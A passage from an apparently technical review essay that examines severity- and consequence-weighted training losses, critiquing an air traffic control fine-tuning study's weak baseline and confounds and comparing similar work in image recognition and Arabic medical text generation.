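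Overlap losses come from image segmentation, where a model marks which pixels belong to an object such as a tumor. The Dice score is twice the overlap between the marked region and the true region, divided by the sum of their sizes. For yes-or-no decisions, it is the same as F1. A Dice loss replaces the counts in this score with probabilities to make it smooth. Pixels that the model correctly leaves unmarked do not appear in the formula, so a large, easy background cannot dominate the loss. Overlap losses therefore address the rarity of a class, but within that class they give the pixels of a small, dangerous lesion no extra weight.

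*Beyond Accuracy Optimization* (Rege Cambrin, Gallipoli and colleagues, 2024) applied losses from computer vision to fine-tuning language models, which means training an existing model further on a particular task. It tested focal loss and Lovász loss, a smooth loss based on the overlap of two regions divided by their combined area. On math word problems and question answering, these losses improved exact-match scores by an average of 36% over cross-entropy, with no extra data. So the choice of loss can matter a good deal in fine-tuning. But neither loss contains information about harm, so a consequence-weighted loss could beat cross-entropy for reasons unrelated to its weights. A fair test would also compare consequence weights with random weights or with focal loss.

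Ranking losses suit systems that produce a list for a person to review from the top. Developers often judge such systems by the area under the precision-recall curve, which plots precision against recall at every possible threshold. A ranking loss can approximate this area. For each true case, the loss divides the number of false cases ranked above that case by the number of all cases ranked at or above it, then averages these fractions. A single example has no ranking, so training needs batches that contain both true and false cases.

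Developers often put extra true cases into each batch when such cases are rare, which can distort precision. For example, a model that finds 75% of taxiways and raises a false alarm on 3.1% of other instructions has a precision of 0.33 when 2% of instructions contain a taxiway, but 0.86 in a batch where 20% do. *Exploring the Algorithm-Dependent Generalization of AUPRC Optimization with List Stability* (Wen, Xu and colleagues, 2022) corrects for this by using the actual share of true cases in the formula and keeping a running estimate of those cases' scores across batches. It also chooses smooth substitutes for the two counts so that the loss is never lower than the true loss. Even a perfect ranking loss would leave out the consequences of errors, since it rewards putting any true case above any false one.

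A loss can also target the worst errors directly. For financial forecasting, *Enhancing Risk Assessment in Transformers with Loss-at-Risk Functions* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) adds a measure of the largest training errors to the average error. This focuses training on numerically large errors, which in finance are close to being the costly ones. In air traffic control, an error that is small in the text, such as one wrong digit, may have serious consequences in flight.

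### Weights that change during training

Some safety requirements don't translate naturally into fixed weights. A developer may want to maximize the lowest recall of any field, so that no field is neglected. The lowest recall is not an average over examples, and the field that has it can change as the model improves. A fixed weight for taxiways would be wasted once another field had the lowest recall.

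*Cost-Sensitive Self-Training for Optimizing Non-Decomposable Metrics* (Rangwani, Ramasubramanian and colleagues, 2023) builds on an existing method that alternates between training the model with the current class weights and measuring each class's recall to shift weight towards the classes where it is low. Suppose three classes start with equal weights and have recalls of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.60. One version of the update multiplies each weight by e^(−recall) and rescales the weights to add up to 1, which gives 0.29, 0.30 and 0.41. Repeating both steps raises the recall of the weakest class until another class becomes the weakest.

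The same approach works for constraints. Rangwani and colleagues maximize average recall while requiring that every class receive at least 95% of an equal share of the model's predictions. The weight for a class grows while the model violates that class's constraint. In principle, a developer could require a recall of 0.99 on altitudes and let training find the weight that achieves it. Constraints may suit safety work better than severity ratings, because experts can probably judge a required recall more easily than a ratio between two harms.

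Their loss also starts from a table with a separate value for every pair of true and predicted classes, so it can give "correct" a worse value than "critical" when the true level is extreme. A single weight per example cannot do this. Rangwani and colleagues combined the loss with self-training, in which the model labels extra data and then trains on it. This substantially raised the lowest recall of any class, with similar accuracy, on a version of CIFAR-10 (a standard set of small photographs) in which some classes are rare.

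The method depends on measuring recall reliably during training. The test set of Chang and colleagues has 13 taxiways, so one more hit raises recall by almost eight percentage points. Weights based on so small a sample would partly reflect chance, especially for the rarest fields.

### Why weights can fade in large networks

In a large network, the loss weights may not affect the finished model, contrary to what the discussion so far has assumed. Large networks often have enough parameters to fit every training example, which leaves no training errors for the weights to shift from some examples to others.

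In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2018) tested this by training networks to tell cats from dogs on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images. They weighted one class up to 256 times as heavily as the other and trained for 1,000 epochs, or full passes through the data. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the networks called dogs. The effect then shrank, and for most weight ratios Byrd and Lipton could no longer distinguish the result from unweighted training. The networks without regularization still misclassified 15 to 20% of test images, so there were still many errors that the weights could have shifted from one class to the other.

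Byrd and Lipton also checked whether the networks agreed on individual images. On average, 82% of the 17 differently weighted models gave an image the same label. Networks that differed only in their random starting point agreed 78% of the time. The figure for the weighted models is somewhat inflated, because each model's label was a majority vote over nine runs, which removes some of the random variation. Even so, a weight ratio of 256 to 1 seems to have mattered little more than the random start.

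The reason lies in the shape of cross-entropy. Call the amount by which the right answer's logit exceeds the wrong one's the margin, m. When m is large, the loss is very nearly e^(−m), and a weight of w changes it to

w × e^(−m) = e^(−(m − ln w))

A weight of 5 therefore has the same effect on the loss as reducing the margin by ln 5, or about 1.6. That is a big change when margins are around 2. But once a network fits all its training data, it can lower the loss further by scaling up its parameters, which makes the margins keep growing. When they reach 100, a difference of 1.6 hardly affects the decision boundary, which separates the inputs a model puts in one class from those it puts in the other.

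For simple linear models, there is a proof that the effect of weighting fades. If a straight line can separate the two classes, gradient descent gradually approaches the line with the widest gap to the nearest points on either side. *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (Wang, Chatterji and colleagues, 2021) explains why weights cannot change this. A weight of 3 is equivalent to including the same point three times, and extra copies of a point do not move the widest gap. The effect of duplicating dangerous examples should therefore fade in the same way. Leaving out part of the routine data did have a lasting effect in Byrd and Lipton's experiments, because it changes which points are in the training set.

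The fading is harmless when the inputs of two classes never overlap. Rangwani and colleagues point out that the best boundary is then the same for all weights, because a perfect classifier makes no errors to trade off against each other. The fading does harm when the classes overlap but the training sample is small enough for the network to memorize. Byrd and Lipton created this situation by flipping 5% of the training labels. Errors on new images were then unavoidable, and the weights should have affected which errors the network made, but they still had little effect. Radio transcripts probably resemble this case, since noise makes some instructions ambiguous and the training sets are small.

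When a linear model can separate the data, the influence of the weights can fade very slowly. Xu and colleagues prove that the model's remaining distance from the widest-gap line shrinks at a rate of 1 / log t, where t is the number of training steps. Going from a thousand steps to a million only halves the bound on that distance. The weights affect how fast the model approaches the line, so they can make a real difference to any training run of ordinary length. When a linear model cannot separate the data, Xu and colleagues find that the weights have a permanent influence, because they fix the position of the boundary in the region where the classes overlap.

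Anything that stops the margins from growing also preserves the effect of the loss weights. Stopping training early does this, and so does L2 regularization, which penalizes large parameters. Byrd and Lipton found that L2 regularization restored part of the effect, as did batch normalization, which rescales the signals inside a network. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training and doesn't limit the size of the parameters, did not restore the effect.

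These remedies make the consequence weights harder to interpret. A weight of 5 may produce a strong preference with one L2 penalty and almost none with another, even though the penalty has nothing to do with how severe the errors are. Byrd and Lipton ask how developers should choose the penalty. The practical answer is to tune the weights and measure how the finished model's errors change as the weights vary.

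Wang and colleagues trace the problem to the exponential tail of cross-entropy and replace it with one that falls more slowly, such as 1/m, where m is the margin. Multiplying 1/m by 5 is equivalent to dividing the margin by 5, rather than subtracting a fixed amount from it, so the weight keeps its effect however large the margins become. On image datasets with rare classes or misleading correlations, their weighted loss beat weighted cross-entropy by up to 9% in test accuracy. The best weights are also different under the new loss. In their theoretical setting, if one class is ten times as common as the other, the rare class needs a weight of about ten cubed, or 1,000, so controllers' severity ratings could not be used directly as weights in such a loss.

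### Margins in place of weights

In *Long-Tail Learning via Logit Adjustment*, Menon, Jayasumana and colleagues (2020) respond to the fading effect of loss weights by changing the logits. They aim for a low balanced error, which is the average of the error rates of all classes, so that rare classes count as much as common ones. During training, they add the logarithm of each class's frequency to its logit. This favors common classes, so the network has to learn higher scores for rare classes to compensate. They leave out the addition when the network is used, and the higher scores for rare classes remain.

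With taxiways in 2% of instructions, the head start for "no taxiway" is ln(0.98/0.02), or 3.9. The loss on an instruction with a taxiway is then

ln(1 + 49e^(−m))

so the network's score for "taxiway" must be 3.9 ahead before the loss treats the case as even. Inverse-frequency weighting gives 50 × ln(1 + e^(−m)) instead. At a margin of zero, the weighted loss is 34.7 and the adjusted one is 3.9. In theory both lead to the lowest balanced error, given unlimited data and a flexible enough model, so any advantage of logit adjustment has to come from the path that training takes. *Disentangling Sampling and Labeling Bias for Learning in Large-Output Spaces*, a 2021 paper on problems with very many classes, sums up earlier results by saying that margin methods generally beat weights on individual examples.

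Wang and colleagues object that the effect of this kind of adjustment fades too, and the formulas support them. At a margin of 10, the adjusted loss is 0.0022 and the weighted one 0.0023, and the two stay almost equal at larger margins. If training continues until the margins are very large, adding a constant to the logits is no better protected from fading than multiplying the loss. Wang and colleagues conclude that logit adjustment also needs regularization or early stopping.

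Subtracting the logarithm of each class's frequency from an ordinary model's logits applies the same correction after training. In the taxiway example, this amounts to lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.02. The correction after training requires reasonably accurate probabilities, and *Balanced Product of Calibrated Experts for Long-Tailed Recognition* (2022) shows that the results can be unbiased only if the model is well calibrated on the training distribution. Both versions also assume that each class looks the same in training and in use. *Long-Tail Learning with Foundation Model* (2023) questions this for rare classes, since a handful of examples may not represent the cases that come up in use. A consequence weight on a rare field has the same problem, because it puts more emphasis on the few available examples without adding variety.

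Menon and colleagues tested logit adjustment as a correction for class frequency, but they note that it could also account for some errors being worse than others. To make a missed taxiway count five times as much, a developer would add ln 5, or about 1.6, to the required lead. Their general formula allows a different lead for each pair of classes. A model that rates readbacks could then need a wide lead for "extreme" over "correct" and a narrow one for "extreme" over "critical", which would match the training loss to weighted downgrade severity more closely than the weights of Chang and colleagues do.

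### Fading in language-model fine-tuning

There is little evidence on whether the effect of loss weights fades in current language models. The closest experiment is Byrd and Lipton's test of BERT, an early Google language model, which they fine-tuned to recognize whether two sentences have the same meaning. The effect faded there too, but slowly. With the most extreme weights, the model's decisions took more than 100 epochs to settle, while developers usually fine-tune BERT for three or four.

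Chang and colleagues trained for three epochs on 2,035 examples to extract fields, and for five epochs on 2,853 examples to judge readbacks. With 16 examples per update, the extraction run took about 380 updates. If their models behave like BERT, training stopped long before the effect of the loss weights could fade. In that case, a developer who trained for longer with the same weights might end up with a model closer to an unweighted one.

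## A weighted loss for air traffic control instructions

Chang and colleagues tested the weighted loss by fine-tuning one language model twice to extract fields, once with consequence weights and once with plain cross-entropy. The weighted version scored a third higher on AR-Geo. The two runs also differed in other ways, so the change of loss may not explain all of this large gain. The unweighted model also failed to learn something that models without fine-tuning learn from a few examples in a prompt.

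### The two training runs

The model was Qwen3-8B, a freely downloadable language model from Alibaba with about eight billion parameters. Chang and colleagues fine-tuned it with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small addition to them. A language model keeps most of its parameters in large matrices. For each such matrix W, LoRA trains two thin matrices, A and B, whose product has the same shape as W:

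new matrix = W + (α / r) × BA

The rank r is the narrow dimension of A and B, and α sets the size of the addition. Chang and colleagues set r to 32 and α to 64. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds 16.8 million numbers, while A and B together hold about 262,000, or 1.6% as many. Training therefore takes little compute. The weighted run took 89 minutes on a single graphics processor.

The training set had 2,035 instructions, and the test set had 500 others. Each training example pairs an instruction with the correct answer in JSON, a structured text format. The answer repeats the instruction, lists its actions, then splits it into labeled pieces. For example, "turn left heading two eight zero" is split into "turn left", labeled as a heading change, and "heading two eight zero", labeled as a heading value.

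In the weighted run, tokens in altitudes, headings, callsigns and runways had the highest weights. Chang and colleagues give the order of the tiers for this task but not their weights, so readers can't calculate how much of the loss came from headings.

| Score on the 500 test instructions | Untrained, basic prompt | Untrained, rules and examples in prompt | Plain cross-entropy | Weighted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
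| F1 | 0.308 | 0.684 | 0.700 | 0.772 |
| Weighted F1 | 0.330 | 0.708 | 0.731 | 0.792 |
| AR-Lin | 0.290 | 0.701 | 0.746 | 0.805 |
| AR-Geo | 0.109 | 0.489 | 0.515 | 0.686 |
| All actions right | 0.432 | 0.548 | 0.464 | 0.638 |
| Strict recovery | 0.080 | 0.372 | 0.396 | 0.584 |

Strict recovery, which requires the model to find exactly the right actions and every field they require, rose from 198 instructions to 292. Recall for headings rose most, from 20.8% to 67.7%.

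Even the weighted model made at least one error in 208 of 500 written instructions. A working system would take speech as input, and in their May study, Chang and colleagues found that realistic voice conditions degraded performance by about an order of magnitude.

Chang and colleagues also trained two other models with the weighted loss. Qwen3-4B rose from 0.041 to 0.648 on AR-Geo, and Llama 3.1 8B rose from 0.057 to 0.697. All three weighted models finished within 0.05 of one another, so the good result for Qwen3-8B was probably not luck. But neither of the other models has a plain cross-entropy run for comparison, so the case for the weights depends entirely on the one unweighted run of Qwen3-8B. That run scored 0.13 below the weighted Qwen3-4B, a model half its size.

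### Other differences between the runs

The weighted model trained for three epochs (about 380 updates) and the baseline for two (about 250), so the weighted model had about 50% more training. The extra epoch might explain much of the gap or very little. A learning curve would help show which, but the paper doesn't include one.

The baseline may also have had a different context length, the most text the model can take in at once. Chang and colleagues say the weighted model reached 0.686 "when trained with the correct context length" of 8,192 tokens, which implies that an earlier attempt used a wrong one, but they don't state the baseline's length separately. The baseline's output files date from three days before the weighted model's. The weighted model's name ends in "v3" and the baseline's in "fast", so the weighted version may have gone through more rounds of adjustment.

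A context that is too short would cut off the end of each training example, where the labeled pieces are. The running times are some evidence that this didn't happen in the baseline run. The baseline took 57 minutes for two epochs, or about 28 minutes per epoch, and the weighted run took about 30 minutes per epoch. If the baseline had processed much less text, it should have been noticeably faster, although other settings could also affect the time.

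The prompts may have differed as well. Chang and colleagues mention that some fine-tuning prompts label connecting words such as "to" and "via" as irrelevant, while others give them their own labels, but they don't say which prompt each run used. They say they have released the fine-tuning code and the trained LoRA matrices, which should let another group compare the settings.

The random choice of test instructions is a smaller concern. Chang and colleagues calculated confidence intervals for several results by bootstrapping. They drew 500 instructions at random from the test set, with repeats allowed, recomputed the score, and did this 1,000 times. GPT-5.4's AR-Geo of 0.541 has an interval of 0.504 to 0.578. They give no interval for the comparison of losses, but if the intervals for the models compared there are about as wide, a gap of 0.171 is far too large to come from the choice of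 test instructions.

A bootstrap can't measure how much the score would change if Chang and colleagues trained the same model again. Each run starts from different random values in the LoRA matrices and may see the examples in a different order. With a small training set, both can change the score. They report only one run for each loss, so the size of this variation is unknown.

### Signs of a weak baseline

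Fine-tuning on 2,035 labeled instructions with plain cross-entropy did little better than putting rules and a handful of examples in the prompt, though that much training data should teach a model far more about the task. On AR-Geo, the prompted Qwen3-8B scored 0.489 without fine-tuning, and the fine-tuned baseline scored 0.515. The two differed by only 12 instructions on strict recovery.

The baseline was even worse than the prompted model at finding the right actions. It got the full set of actions right in 46.4% of instructions, compared with 54.8% for the prompted model and 43.2% for the model with the basic prompt. Training on two thousand examples, each with its actions listed, had therefore improved on the basic prompt by 16 instructions out of 500. Missed actions lower AR-Geo considerably, because each one scores zero.

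Headings are the clearest sign. Chang and colleagues tested four kinds of prompt on four untrained models, including Qwen3-8B, and averaged the results.

| Model | Recall for headings | AR-Geo |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained, basic prompt | 20.9% | 0.319 |
| Untrained, rules in prompt | 31.1% | 0.421 |
| Untrained, examples in prompt | 74.0% | 0.638 |
| Untrained, rules and examples in prompt | 76.9% | 0.598 |
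| Qwen3-8B, plain cross-entropy | 20.8% | 0.515 |
| Qwen3-8B, weighted loss | 67.7% | 0.686 |

The first four rows are averages over four models, three of which are stronger than Qwen3-8B, so they can't be compared directly with the last two rows. Still, the baseline's recall for headings is about the same as that of models that weren't trained on this task and saw only one or two examples. If headings are as common in the training set as in the test set, the baseline was trained on about 400 of them, each extracted and labeled as the test requires.

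Something probably went wrong with the baseline, or its training stopped far too early. The 0.171 difference is therefore between the weighted run and a model that had not learned the task properly. A well-trained model with plain cross-entropy might score between 0.515 and 0.686, or higher.

Chang and colleagues instead attribute many extraction failures to a mismatch between standard training objectives and the consequences of errors, and say the weighted loss moves the model's capacity towards critical fields. A problem for this explanation is that examples in the prompt took untrained models from 0.319 to 0.638 on AR-Geo without any change to the training loss.

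### What heading recall measures

Recall for headings depends heavily on where the model cuts the sentence, because a heading left joined to the turn gets no credit. Models that had not been fine-tuned for the task usually kept the number. In the 93 test instructions with a numeric heading, GPT-5.4 kept it in the heading or in the neighboring action 86 times, and DeepSeek V4 Flash did so 87 times. Qwen3-8B, which Chang and colleagues later fine-tuned, kept it 69 times, or 74%. Better training could recover the roughly one quarter of numbers that Qwen3-8B lost, but for most of the numbers it kept, the model only had to learn where to cut the sentence.

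The effects of the different prompts fit this. Recall rose by only 10 percentage points with written rules that "left" and "right" belong to the action and the word "heading" belongs with the number. It rose by 53 points with examples that showed where to divide the phrase. Two examples can show a model how the annotators divide a phrase, but they can't make it much better at understanding directions.

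*Air Traffic Control Using Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar effect in another task, in which nine models wrote the controller's side of a conversation. Adding an example transcript to the prompt made eight of them sound more like a real controller but did not improve their scores from an automated judge. The judge's ratings agreed reasonably well with human ratings of 180 outputs. The paper concludes that examples teach the style of controller speech rather than the decisions behind it.

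Chang and colleagues say that the higher weight on heading tokens directly explains the gain in heading recall. This is doubtful because the model sets the boundary between pieces before it writes any heading token. After "turn left", it either closes the quotation marks and starts a new piece or continues with the word "heading". During training, the model is always given the correct preceding text, so the boundary is already in place when it reaches the heading. The extra weight then mostly rewards it for copying a number from the prompt.

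The heading weight can affect the boundary only indirectly, through parameters that both decisions share, unless the code also puts a high weight on the closing quotation mark. An extra epoch would train the boundary directly.

The cut does matter if other software reads the heading from its own field. But when a model always makes the same wrong cut, a few lines of code can move the number to the right place, whereas no code can restore a number that the model has dropped. Chang and colleagues counted the surviving numbers only for untrained models, so it is unclear how many headings the weighted loss saved. If the baseline already kept nine numbers out of ten, the loss could have saved at most one in ten.

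However, the boundary problem can't explain the whole gain. Of the 103 headings in the test set, the weighted model recovered about 48 more than the baseline. Even if missing the heading was the baseline's only error in each of those instructions, fixing it would account for only about half of the 94 extra instructions with strict recovery and about 0.10 of the 0.171 gain in AR-Geo. The rest most likely came from better recognition of actions, since the weighted model got all the actions right in 87 more instructions.

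### Whether dangerous fields gained most

If the consequence weights work as intended, fields with high weights should improve more than fields with low ones. Weighted F1 should then rise more than ordinary F1.

The weighted loss raised ordinary F1 by 0.072 and weighted F1 by slightly less, 0.061. The baseline's weighted score was higher, which left less room for improvement, but the weighted loss also removed similar shares of the remaining error, 24% and 23%. These totals show no sign that learning shifted towards the dangerous fields.

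Every score in the first table improved, as one would expect if the model had more training or a better setup. The weights could also have caused the improvement, but for a reason that has little to do with consequences. They reduce the share of the loss that comes from words outside any field, so all the fields count for more in training. Equal weights on every field might work just as well.

Results for each field would help to separate these explanations, but Chang and colleagues report recall after fine-tuning only for headings, which are fairly common, appearing in 99 of the 500 test instructions (19.8%). Taxiways appear in only 13 (2.6%) and would be a better test of whether weights protect a field that ordinary training neglects, although recall measured on so few instructions would be very uncertain.

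The paper also does not report recall for conditions, even though untrained models missed this field most often. They missed a condition in half of the 3,330 cases where an action's AR-Geo score fell below 0.10. Adding examples to the prompt raised average recall for conditions from 18.8% to 59.1%, but it is unknown whether the weighted loss did better.

### Judging readbacks

Chang and colleagues also trained three models to judge readbacks, with a loss that gave the highest weights to the risk level and to the most severe errors. They used 2,853 pairs of instructions and readbacks for training and another 1,000 for testing. They did not train any model on this task with plain cross-entropy, so the experiment can show that fine-tuning helps but not that the weighting helps.

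Fine-tuning raised accuracy on risk levels from between 0.244 and 0.382 to between 0.906 and 0.936. But before fine-tuning, the models faced a harder task than these numbers suggest. In this test, the type of error determines the risk level. The basic prompt left out this rule and had the models judge the risk for themselves, so they had to guess it. Fine-tuning gave them thousands of examples of the rule.

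A prompt can produce some of the same improvement. When Chang and colleagues gave DeepSeek V4 Flash the rule and some examples, without training it, its accuracy on risk levels rose from 0.646 to 0.878.

The dangerous downgrade rate is harder to interpret, because the published numbers don't fit its definition. The definition divides the number of underrated readbacks by all 1,000 test examples. After fine-tuning, Llama 3.1 8B had a rate of 0.080, which would mean 80 underrated readbacks. But its accuracy on risk levels was 0.936, so it got only 64 risk levels wrong in total.

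The numbers do fit if the rates are shares of the 700 readbacks that contain an error. Llama then underrated 56 of them, which is possible. The last digits of the rates also support this reading, because a whole number divided by 700 and rounded to three decimals never ends in 2, 5 or 8, and none of the 13 rates in the main results does. On this reading, GPT-4o mini underrated 46% of the faulty readbacks rather than the 66% that the written definition implies, and Qwen-Plus underrated 5% rather than 7%.

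| Model | Risk-level accuracy | Dangerous downgrade rate | Underrated, of 700 faulty readbacks | Other wrong risk levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.330 → 0.930 | 0.240 → 0.060 | 168 → 42 | 502 → 28 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.382 → 0.906 | 0.157 → 0.083 | 110 → 58 | 508 → 36 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.244 → 0.936 | 0.031 → 0.080 | 22 → 56 | 734 → 8 |

The last column contains ratings that were too high, together with any answers that the scoring program could not read.

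After training, both Qwen models underrated fewer errors, but the number Llama underrated rose from 22 to 56. That increase is too large to be an accident of the test sample, and it happened even though Chang and colleagues designed the weights to reduce this kind of mistake.

The untrained Llama avoided underrating danger mainly by treating almost everything as dangerous. It was right about whether a readback was correct in 70.6% of cases, barely above the 70% it would have scored by calling every readback faulty. Controllers would soon ignore a monitor that raised so many false alarms. Fine-tuning nearly eliminated the false alarms, which makes the trained model more useful. But 56 of its 64 remaining mistakes underrate the danger, compared with 22 of the untrained model's 756.

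Most of these 56 were probably complete misses. Llama gave the wrong verdict on whether the readback was correct in 56 cases. If its verdicts and risk levels are consistent, at most eight of those were false alarms, so it accepted a faulty readback as correct in at least 48. Almost all of its underratings were also by a single level. The level just above "correct" is high risk, which covers a wrong or missing speed or frequency, or a dropped condition.

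Dropped conditions are the most likely cause. Chang and colleagues say that fine-tuned models still tend to treat a condition as a detail, and that the training set has relatively few examples of this error.

The weights did little to counteract this. High-risk examples had a multiplier of 1.0 and correct readbacks 0.7. If a model can't tell whether a readback is correct or has a high-risk error, those multipliers lower the probability at which it should report the error from 50% to 41% (0.7/1.7). The stronger multipliers of 1.5 and 2.0 directed training to critical and extreme errors, which usually involve an obvious change to a number or a callsign and were not the kind the model was missing.

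The improvement in Qwen3-8B's downgrade rate may not need any fine-tuning either. With rules and examples in its prompt, the original model underrated 62 faulty readbacks, compared with 58 for the fine-tuned model. The published interval for the fine-tuned model runs from 0.056 to 0.115, so the two are indistinguishable. Although the training weights target underrating, fine-tuning this model mainly reduced overrating. The prompted model got 412 other risk levels wrong, and the fine-tuned model got 36 wrong.

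### A comparison that could isolate the weights

A fair test would keep the prompt, context length and number of epochs the same and change only the loss. It would train each version several times with different random seeds, the numbers that determine the starting values and the order of the examples. Four versions would be enough for the extraction task:

- plain cross-entropy
- the consequence weights
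- the same weights, shuffled among the fields, so that speeds might get the weight of altitudes
- one equal weight for all fields, and a lower one for everything else

The shuffled version matters most because it concentrates the loss as unevenly as the consequence weights do, but its weights are unrelated to danger. Fields differ in length and frequency, so each seed should use a different shuffle, and the researchers should rescale the weights so that fields keep the same total share of the loss.

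If the consequence weights beat the shuffled and equal ones, the controllers' judgements helped. If all three weighted versions do equally well and beat plain cross-entropy, the benefit comes from emphasizing fields over the rest of the answer, and training doesn't need a severity survey. If all four score about the same, the original gain came from the weak baseline.

The researchers should include more taxiways in the test set, report recall for every field, and count separately how often each model keeps the right number, wherever it cuts the phrase. Otherwise a version that merely learns the annotators' boundaries sooner would again look safer.

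Training each version with five seeds would take 20 runs. At 89 minutes each, they would take about 30 hours on the single processor that Chang and colleagues used. The readback task needs the same comparison, with weights shuffled among the risk levels and with separate counts of underrated and overrated errors. Its runs take 17 minutes each, so 20 would take less than six hours.

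## Weighted losses in medicine, image recognition and driving

The air traffic control experiment compared one weighted run with one unweighted run. An older image recognition trial, *CAMRI Loss* (Nishiyama, Fukuchi and colleagues, 2023), trained every version ten times. It aimed to raise a network's recall on one important class of image without lowering its overall accuracy. For example, if a car that reads road signs mistakes a stop sign for something else, it may drive into an intersection without stopping, whereas confusing two kinds of no-parking sign does little harm.

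### One important class of image

An image classifier turns each picture into a list of numbers, which defines a direction in space. Its last layer holds one reference direction for each class. In the CAMRI loss, the score for a class depends on the angle θ between the picture's direction and the class's direction:

score = s × cos θ

The constant s sets how sharply the probabilities respond to the angle, and the network predicts the class with the smallest angle. During training, CAMRI adds a margin to θ, but only for pictures of the important class. Suppose a picture of a cat lies 60 degrees from "cat" and 70 degrees from "dog", so the network classifies it correctly. With the margin of 11.25 degrees that Nishiyama and colleagues used for cats, the loss is calculated as if the first angle were 71.25 degrees. This makes "dog" the closer class in the loss, so training keeps moving the picture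 towards "cat". Logit adjustment, the method of Menon and colleagues, is similar but requires a margin between the logits.

Nishiyama and colleagues used three image datasets: CIFAR-10, German road signs (43 classes) and animal photographs (50 classes). In each dataset, they treated three classes in turn as important. They chose these by difficulty rather than danger, taking the classes with the lowest, second-lowest and median recall under plain cross-entropy. The three road signs were the 80 km/h limit, the end of that limit and the end of a no-passing zone.

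The researchers tried many settings for each method and averaged ten runs of each setting. They discarded settings with lower accuracy than plain cross-entropy and reported the highest recall among the rest. CAMRI had the highest recall for eight of the nine classes, with gains of 0.6 to 9.3 percentage points. For the ninth class, cats, weighted cross-entropy gained 6.4 points and CAMRI gained 5.4. Weighted cross-entropy had a setting that met the accuracy requirement for only two other classes, both road signs, where CAMRI's recall was 0.6 and 1.5 points higher. Recall on those signs varied by several points from run to run.

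The trial also included ArcFace, a loss that puts the same kind of margin on every class. Comparing the two losses helps separate the effect of the margin from the effect of applying it to one class. ArcFace's gain was at least half of CAMRI's for seven of the nine classes, and much of the benefit therefore did not depend on marking a class as important. But CAMRI had higher recall for all nine, which suggests that applying the margin to one class also helped.

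The comparison with weighted cross-entropy is less fair. The smallest weight tried was 4, and a weight of 2 might have preserved accuracy for more classes. Nishiyama and colleagues also tried 63 combinations of settings for CAMRI but only ten for weighted cross-entropy. They describe no separate validation set, so they seem to have picked the best settings by their test scores, which favors CAMRI.

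The rule against any loss of accuracy also fits poorly with a safety goal. The next table shows the results of looking only for the highest recall. Each cell gives recall on the important class, then overall accuracy.

| Important class | Plain cross-entropy | Weighted cross-entropy | CAMRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.738 / 0.879 | 0.825 / 0.863 | 0.865 / 0.720 |
| Dog | 0.834 / 0.879 | 0.897 / 0.848 | 0.920 / 0.727 |
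| Airplane | 0.888 / 0.879 | 0.937 / 0.872 | 0.920 / 0.650 |
| End of 80 km/h limit | 0.760 / 0.980 | 0.831 / 0.979 | 0.843 / 0.874 |
| Mouse | 0.118 / 0.651 | 0.137 / 0.522 | 0.130 / 0.667 |

The CIFAR-10 test set has 1,000 pictures of each class, so weighted cross-entropy found 49 more of the 1,000 airplanes and made about 119 more errors on the other 9,000 pictures. That trade is worthwhile for anyone who considers a missed airplane more than 2.4 times as bad as another error, but the accuracy rule excludes it. For the road sign in the table, weighting raised recall by 7.1 points and lowered accuracy by 0.1 points.

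Recall on other classes can fall even when overall accuracy stays constant. When cats were the important class, CAMRI's recall on birds and dogs fell at a setting that preserved overall accuracy. With road signs, a developer would have to check that recall had not fallen for another sign that is dangerous to miss.

Neither loss helped much with mice. Many of the mouse pictures are blurred or show a small gray animal that blends into the background. Even a larger, pretrained network with plain cross-entropy reached a recall of only 0.153. Weighting can't add information that the pictures lack, and here it lowered accuracy by 13 points while raising recall by only two.

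### Severity weights for medical answers

In medicine, the severity of a case is harder to establish than the class of a picture. Alansary, Mohamed and Hamdi (2026), in *Severity-Aware Weighted Loss for Arabic Medical Text Generation*, fine-tuned ten small language models to answer patients' questions, using 32,000 questions with answers from health professionals. The data had no severity labels, so another language model read each question and estimated the probability that the case was non-critical, neutral or critical. This classifier was right about 52% of the time. It labeled 46% of the cases non-critical, so if the true share is similar, always answering "non-critical" would be right nearly as often.

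The three probabilities set the weight of the whole answer. In the version that worked best, the weight is

w = 0.5 × P(non-critical) + 1 × P(neutral) + 1.5 × P(critical)

Because the probabilities add up to 1, this equals 1 + 0.5 × (P(critical) − P(non-critical)). A confident classifier could produce weights from 0.5 to 1.5, but in the published examples the classifier is unsure and the weights stay close to 1. For a question about a lump in the neck, the probabilities are 32%, 32% and 36%, and the weight is 1.02. A question about swollen gums gets 0.955, and one about turmeric and blood pressure gets 0.97. If these examples are typical, a question about a possible tumor counts only 7% more than one about swollen gums. Every word of an answer also gets the same weight, so the advice to see an oncologist counts no more than the words around it.

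Alansary and colleagues tried three strengths of weighting. Mild weighting replaces the 0.5 in the simplified formula with 0.25, and strong weighting replaces it with 0.75. The medium strength, which they call balanced, gave the best score for all ten models. Four of them show how uneven the pattern is:

| Model | No fine-tuning | Plain cross-entropy | Mild | Balanced | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
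| AraGPT2-Medium | 59.16% | 60.14% | 60.48% | 67.18% | 60.55% |
| LFM2-700M | 63.46% | 63.88% | 64.63% | 67.18% | 64.25% |
| Dialect-ar-gpt-2021 | 60.41% | 60.73% | 62.12% | 67.13% | 60.52% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 57.83% | 57.96% | 58.68% | 66.86% | 65.15% |

The weights seem unlikely to explain these gains. As the strength goes from mild to balanced to strong, the weight of the neck lump only rises from 1.01 to 1.02 to 1.03. It is hard to see why such small changes would raise AraGPT2-Medium's score by almost seven points and then lower it again. Some other difference between the runs seems a more likely cause, and Alansary and colleagues report no repeated runs that could rule this out.

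They also never define the percentages. If the percentages measure similarity to the professional's answer, as would be natural for such data, an answer could score well and still leave out the one urgent instruction. The score covers all cases, so it doesn't show whether answers to critical questions improved or answers to minor ones got worse. A trial could measure harm more directly by counting how often a model fails to send an urgent patient to a doctor. Severity metrics such as CRIMSON would allow a similar test for radiology reports, with a separate count of missed urgent findings.

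### The near side of an object

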